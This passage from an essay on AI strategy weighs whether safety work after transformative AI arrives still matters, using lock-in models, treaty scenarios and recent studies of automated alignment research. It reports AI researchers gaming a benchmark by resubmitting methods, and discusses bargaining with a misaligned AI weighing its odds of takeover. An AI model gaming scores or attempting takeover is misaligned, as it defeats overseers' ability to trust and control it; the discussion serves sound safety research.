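AI-enforced treaties could make such an arrangement firmer. Governments might welcome them as a way to avoid wars and trade disputes, but if a treaty had no end date, the machines would keep enforcing it and neither side could order them to stop. Countries could also use AI enforcement to lock in their internal order and keep their share of world power indefinitely. The world might then be divided among permanent regimes, some excellent and some terrible.

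### What later workers could change before a settlement

Suppose that ten years after transformative AI arrives, three blocs agree to divide the star systems within reach. One gets 50%, another 30% and the third 20%. AIs in all three will enforce the borders and forbid each bloc from interfering in the others' territory. The third bloc treats digital minds as property, and nobody has yet decided whether such minds can suffer.

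The treaty negotiator has most of the influence here, but only until the blocs sign. The negotiator could ask for a clause protecting digital minds everywhere, or for part of space to remain unclaimed until people know more. The rule for amendments may matter more than either. If each of the three blocs has an independent 50% chance of accepting some future improvement, it has a 50% chance of passing under a rule that requires two votes, but only 12.5% under a rule that requires all three. With 20 blocs and a unanimity rule, the chance would be about one in a million. In practice, persuading some blocs might help to persuade the rest, but adding blocs generally makes a unanimity treaty harder to change.

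No bloc will sign the treaty unless it can trust the AIs that the others are building, so an alignment researcher could determine whether the treaty happens. A researcher who doubted the treaty was wise could say that the methods were not ready. Before the AIs that would enforce it took command, an auditor could test them on disputes that the text does not clearly cover and report any interpretation the negotiators had not intended.

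Once the AIs are in command, most of this work on the borders is over. People could still try to persuade the third bloc to treat digital minds better, if the ban on interference still let them broadcast arguments. Nearly everything inside the other two blocs might remain undecided. This kind of settlement would come closest to the future that the strong objection describes, except that the decisive work would happen in the ten years after transformative AI arrives.

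### Why counting the powers is not enough

Having several powers therefore does not guarantee an open and steerable future, since they can drift into a result nobody wants or divide the universe permanently. Nor is it necessary, because a dominant coalition could leave important questions open, for example by delaying the settlement of space, limiting its leaders' terms and letting its members experiment with different laws. It could also stop the competition that puts anyone who takes time for human review at a disadvantage, which separate rivals would find much harder.

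MacAskill thinks that a world dictator would be less likely than a freer society to reflect at length, because a dictator doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments. People who become dictators may also be unusually cruel. A coalition of democracies would have more internal debate, but no outside rival would punish it for its mistakes.

The coalition would also have to resist the temptation to make permanent decisions for as long as it ruled. It might try to do so by adopting a permanent rule against them. That rule would be a small lock-in, and MacAskill warns that fixing even a few minimal norms could lead step by step to much more. Even so, a single coalition whose members could amend its rules by majority vote might leave later generations more to decide than 20 powers bound by a treaty that could be changed only by unanimous consent.

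## What work after arrival is worth when lock-in is uncertain

Nobody knows which of these worlds will follow the arrival of transformative AI, so anyone choosing between early and late work has to weigh each world by its probability. No one has measured these probabilities, and the numbers in the calculations are illustrative unless a source is named.

### The chance that all five premises hold

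The strong objection holds only if *Ability*, *Timing*, *Use*, *Completeness* and *No influence* are all true. If each has an 80% chance given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be 90% sure of the objection, someone would have to be about 98% sure of each premise, given the ones before it.

The premises tend to be true together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were unrelated gives the wrong answer. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each premise has a 95% chance of being true in a fast takeoff and a 40% chance in a slow one. Each premise is then 67.5% likely overall, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 14%. The right answer is 39%, the average of the 77% chance that all five hold in a fast takeoff and the 1% chance that they do in a slow one.

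Work after arrival could be worthless even if the objection fails. For example, *Ability* might be false because the distant future is too chaotic for anyone to lock in, in which case nobody could steer it either. If *Timing* is only slightly wrong and lock-in comes three weeks after arrival, later work could still be worth very little. It is therefore more useful to estimate how long the outcome would stay open than to decide whether the objection succeeds.

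### How long the outcome might stay open

Let p be the chance that the outcome is already fixed at arrival. If it isn't, let h be the yearly rate at which lock-in happens afterwards. With a constant rate, an outcome that is open at arrival stays open for 1/h years on average, so

expected open time = (1 − p)/h

When h is small, it is roughly the chance of lock-in each year. An h of 1 means a 63% chance of lock-in within the first year and an average wait of one year.

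| | Slower lock-in | Faster lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outcome is fixed at arrival (p) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Yearly rate of lock-in afterwards (h) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected open time | 6 years | About 5 weeks |
| Chance that the outcome is still open after 1 year | 54% | 4% |
| Chance that the outcome is still open after 5 years | 36% | Under 0.1% |

If people have five years to work before arrival, the share of their expected useful time that comes after arrival is slightly more than half in the slower case but only 2% in the faster case.

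The six-year average can mislead planners because it combines a 40% chance of no time before lock-in with a small chance of several decades. A project that finishes two years after arrival has about a 50% chance of being done before lock-in, while one that needs ten years has a 22% chance.

Someone who finds both cases equally plausible should average the two open times, which gives about three years. Averaging the inputs instead gives p = 0.65 and h = 0.55, which imply an open time of less than eight months. The first method is correct because only one of the cases will turn out to be true. Uncertainty about how fast lock-in would come therefore tends to favour work after arrival.

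The formula also treats lock-in as all or nothing. If lock-in were partial, as it could be under MacAskill's estimate of a one-third fall in variance, some later work would keep its value after the first lock-in.

### Adjusting for steerability and impact

A year after arrival may be worth more or less than a year before it. Let s be how steerable the outcome is after arrival compared with before, and m how much a person gets done in a year compared with before. Later work is then worth

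(1 − p)/h × s × m

in years of early work. If s is 0.5 and m is 1, the slower case gives 3 years, or 60% of the value of the five years before arrival. The faster case gives about 18 days, or 1%. To match the early work in the faster case, s × m would have to be 50.

RAND's model, in which late intervention achieved less, is one reason to set s below 1. Ord gave reasons for both early and late work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Early workers have to guess at problems they can't see yet, but they can set the course of a field while it is still easy to redirect, build skills and recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a large workforce that starts late can't make up the lost time. On this account, people should do more groundwork early and leave more detailed work until they can see the problem.

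### Who could still influence the outcome

The *No influence* premise sets s to zero. It is hard to believe that this holds for everyone, because a government or company that wants to lock in the future still needs people to decide what to lock in. In a conversation with Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill gave the example of AI character, meaning how AI systems are disposed to respond to ethical dilemmas, political questions and harmful requests. He expects AIs to advise heads of state and run armies, and people to hand them more and more decisions over a number of years. A handful of companies now decide these systems' character, and even in the leading ones only a few people make that decision.

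People inside AI companies might have more influence after transformative AI arrives than before, since their systems would be doing more of the world's work. Nearly everyone else might have less. An outside researcher, for example, could publish a better way to train AI character, but someone inside a company would have to adopt it.

Later workers could also keep decisions reversible. MacAskill opposes aiming directly at a particular utopia because today's best guess could contain errors nobody can see yet. He compares his alternative to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for deliberation and left room to experiment. If people in the slower case used end dates, second votes and similar rules to cut h from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected open time would double from 6 years to 12, a gain longer than the whole period of work before arrival.

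MacAskill thinks governments would be more likely to write such rules if several democracies built superintelligence together. Each would want an AI constitution that stopped the AI from helping any member country's leader seize power. Suppose each of five members had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five would is about 1 in 3,000, but the chance that at least one would is 67%. The coalition would therefore need rules that still worked if a member became authoritarian. A common shock, such as a war, could also turn several members authoritarian at once.

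Early lock-in is most plausible if misaligned AI takes over. Even then, MacAskill thinks there would be a period before takeover when people could bargain with an AI that wasn't sure of winning. They could pay it to reveal that it was misaligned, or to give evidence about other AIs. The price would depend on its chance of success and its attitude to risk. An AI that valued money in proportion to the amount, and had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy of about $1 quadrillion, would want $500 trillion to give up the attempt. With a one in a billion chance, it would accept $1 million. MacAskill wants developers to make AIs risk-averse about resources so that they would settle for less.

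No court would currently enforce such a contract, and an AI whose developers control its surroundings couldn't easily tell a real offer from a test. Lawyers and legislators could work on the enforcement problem after arrival as well as before, but they would have to finish while the AI still doubted that it could win.

All of these people need both access and authority. An auditor who can read a company's logs but can't delay a deployment lacks authority, and a legislator who can ban a system but can't find out how it works lacks access. Much of this can be arranged before arrival, for instance by passing a law that lets auditors stop a deployment. Passing the law would be early work, but it would achieve nothing unless somebody used the law after arrival.

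### Forethought's estimates for three arrival dates

The date of arrival also affects how much people can achieve. Forethought's note of January 2026 compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates two kinds of impact:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction someone makes in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value the future would have without a takeover.
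- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement someone makes in that value, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

The note gives two separate estimates, one from each author, of the value of a future without AI takeover, on a scale where 1 means a near-best future is certain. Each estimate is the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough people with good values have power, and that these people reflect and bargain well.

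| Date of automated AI research | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first author's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the ranking of the dates. Both authors gave 2027 a lower value than 2035 mainly because a fast takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely. They marked 2045 down because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably control more of the future.

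The first author's figures make preventing a takeover worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the second author's make it worth 54% more. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. It is less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. The community's resources have grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply them by two to six.

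Forethought tentatively thinks that trajectory impact is greater if transformative AI arrives more than ten years from now, because people would then be more likely to avoid a takeover. It couldn't tell whether improving the future would also be easier.

The authors call this a rough research note and several of its inputs "illegible guesses". They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the shortest timeline first. Their comparison also leaves out how likely each date is. The gap between the authors' estimates is larger than most of the differences between dates, since the first author's value for 2027 is nearly five times the second's.

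The note compares dates of arrival and doesn't measure the value of working after arrival, but it does bear on that question. By either author's estimates, a world that avoided AI takeover would still be likely to miss a near-best future, and the failures they list could happen at any time in the next century. People could work to prevent many of them after arrival. Forethought also thinks a slower takeoff might let funders hire as many controlled, human-level AI workers as they could afford, which would be a use for money after arrival.

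### Handing unfinished research to AI

A research project may be worth starting even if its founders expect to run out of time, provided that AI can continue the work. The forum post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an incomplete research agenda could guide the research that later AIs do. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on. The post applies this mainly to theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which would take human researchers decades to put to practical use.

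A twelve-year programme that is half finished at arrival would need six more years at human speed. The probability that the outcome would still be open by then is 33% in the slower case and 0.02% in the faster one. If AI did the remaining research ten times as fast, the programme would need about seven months, and the probabilities would rise to 57% and 5%.

Commenters on the post questioned whether anyone would give the AI this work. One thought a company's leaders would have to respect an agenda before they devoted computing power to it, so current researchers should make their work credible to those leaders. Another answered that outsiders could use the best public models themselves, as they do today, since only one leading company would need to keep selling access. Others expected companies to use most of their computing power internally once AI could automate research, or to withdraw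 public access to models that were too useful for cyberattacks. Outsiders might then have only models that were three months old, which could be very far behind if progress had sped up.

Another commenter guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of this research by a factor of ten, since it takes time away from monitoring current systems or working on policy. A flawed agenda could also do harm by directing AI researchers towards bad ideas. These are good reasons to be selective. An unfinished agenda is most worth handing over if it includes a way to check the answer, because people may not be able to trust the AI that produces it.

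A reader also compared this with research on ageing, where scientists must follow people for decades. AI could analyse the data quickly but couldn't collect thirty years of it in a month. Safety researchers might similarly start keeping long-running records now, such as how often officials overrule an AI's advice, and leave the analysis until later.

### What AI safety researchers can already do

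AI can already do some of this research where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

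The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten problems, including on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. They also worked on larger models. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the AI, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas at all, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. But the AI's ability to repeat attempts cheaply is also an advantage. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

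Chen and colleagues also tested something close to handing over an agenda. In 30 runs, the AI researchers started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so AI researchers may not need human guidance on problems with a clear score. The experiment is weaker evidence about decision theory, where nobody has a score to improve.

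In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI helps align the next, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught AI researchers cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

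Choosing what to research seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI-written safety proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. From these judgements they built a test of 92 pairs of proposals in which confident researchers judged one clearly better. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than chance.

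The gap between humans and models may be smaller than it looks. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which agreement was likely. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in more than 90,000 proposals by six models in four research areas. The models saw only literature up to 2025, and the test compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models often chose similar tasks and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. In blind ratings, experts placed the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success.

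Together, these results suggest that people would still be useful soon after arrival for choosing problems and deciding how to measure success. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI can work on tasks where "number go up" is the goal, but someone still has to decide which numbers are worth raising. People might not keep this advantage for long if models' judgement improves as quickly as their coding did.

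### AI labour on both sides of the calculation

AI could make safety research much faster, but it could also bring lock-in closer. In Cotra's square-root model, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes safety research about 3.2 times as fast. If the pace of lock-in doesn't change, the six open years in the slower case allow about 19 years' worth of research at the old speed. If AI also brings lock-in ten times sooner, the six years become about seven months, which allow only about 1.9 years' worth.

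There are reasons to expect capabilities research to gain more from automation than alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can measure whether a new model is more capable, but can't safely test whether it would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Alignment researchers have to use indirect tests and judge what the results imply. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Five AI researchers could complete hundreds of trials in 48 hours if training and testing a model took half an hour, but only five if each trial took two days.

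Bad research could make later work harmful. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI researchers will produce convincing safety assessments with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that people can spot. Developers might then rely on such an assessment and release a dangerous system. In other fields, later experiments would usually expose the error, but here the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. A company that automated its safety research carelessly could therefore make m negative.

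In the same model, ten times the labour makes the whole field 3.2 times as productive, but if AI and human workers can replace each other, one additional person adds only about 32% as much as before. With s still at 0.5, a person's later work in the slower case would be worth about one year of early work instead of three. The period after arrival could therefore produce more safety research than all the years before it, even though each person contributed less.

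That discount does not apply to people who do what AI can't or isn't allowed to do. In this model, a head of research who raised safety's share of computing power from 10% to 40% would double the speed of safety research. *AI for AI safety* lists lack of time and political will among the main practical obstacles to using AI labour for safety research. People with authority could provide both after arrival, for example by agreeing to delay a more powerful model while AI researchers tested the current one.

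The timing is also uncertain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) reports early evidence that it can't, and Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. If Owen and Ord are right, lock-in might come more slowly, and people would have longer to contribute before AI replaced them.

### People alive after arrival

Safety work could help people alive at the time even if the long-run future were already fixed. Suppose an engineer's work cut 0.001 percentage points from the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, that would save an average of 8,000 lives a year, whatever happened in the distant future. A regulator who stopped hospitals from using a faulty diagnostic system would also help patients.

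*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that society's best options today do much more good in the far future than in the near future. People who agree might still put nearly all their effort into work before arrival. But the argument applies only if people can influence the far future. If the strong objection is true, nobody can after arrival, and longtermists alive then would have to choose options by their effects on the present and near future. Safety work would then have to compete with other ways of helping people, such as the malaria nets that the paper uses as its benchmark for near-term good. Preventing an AI disaster could compare well with these, but making a chatbot slightly more polite probably would not.
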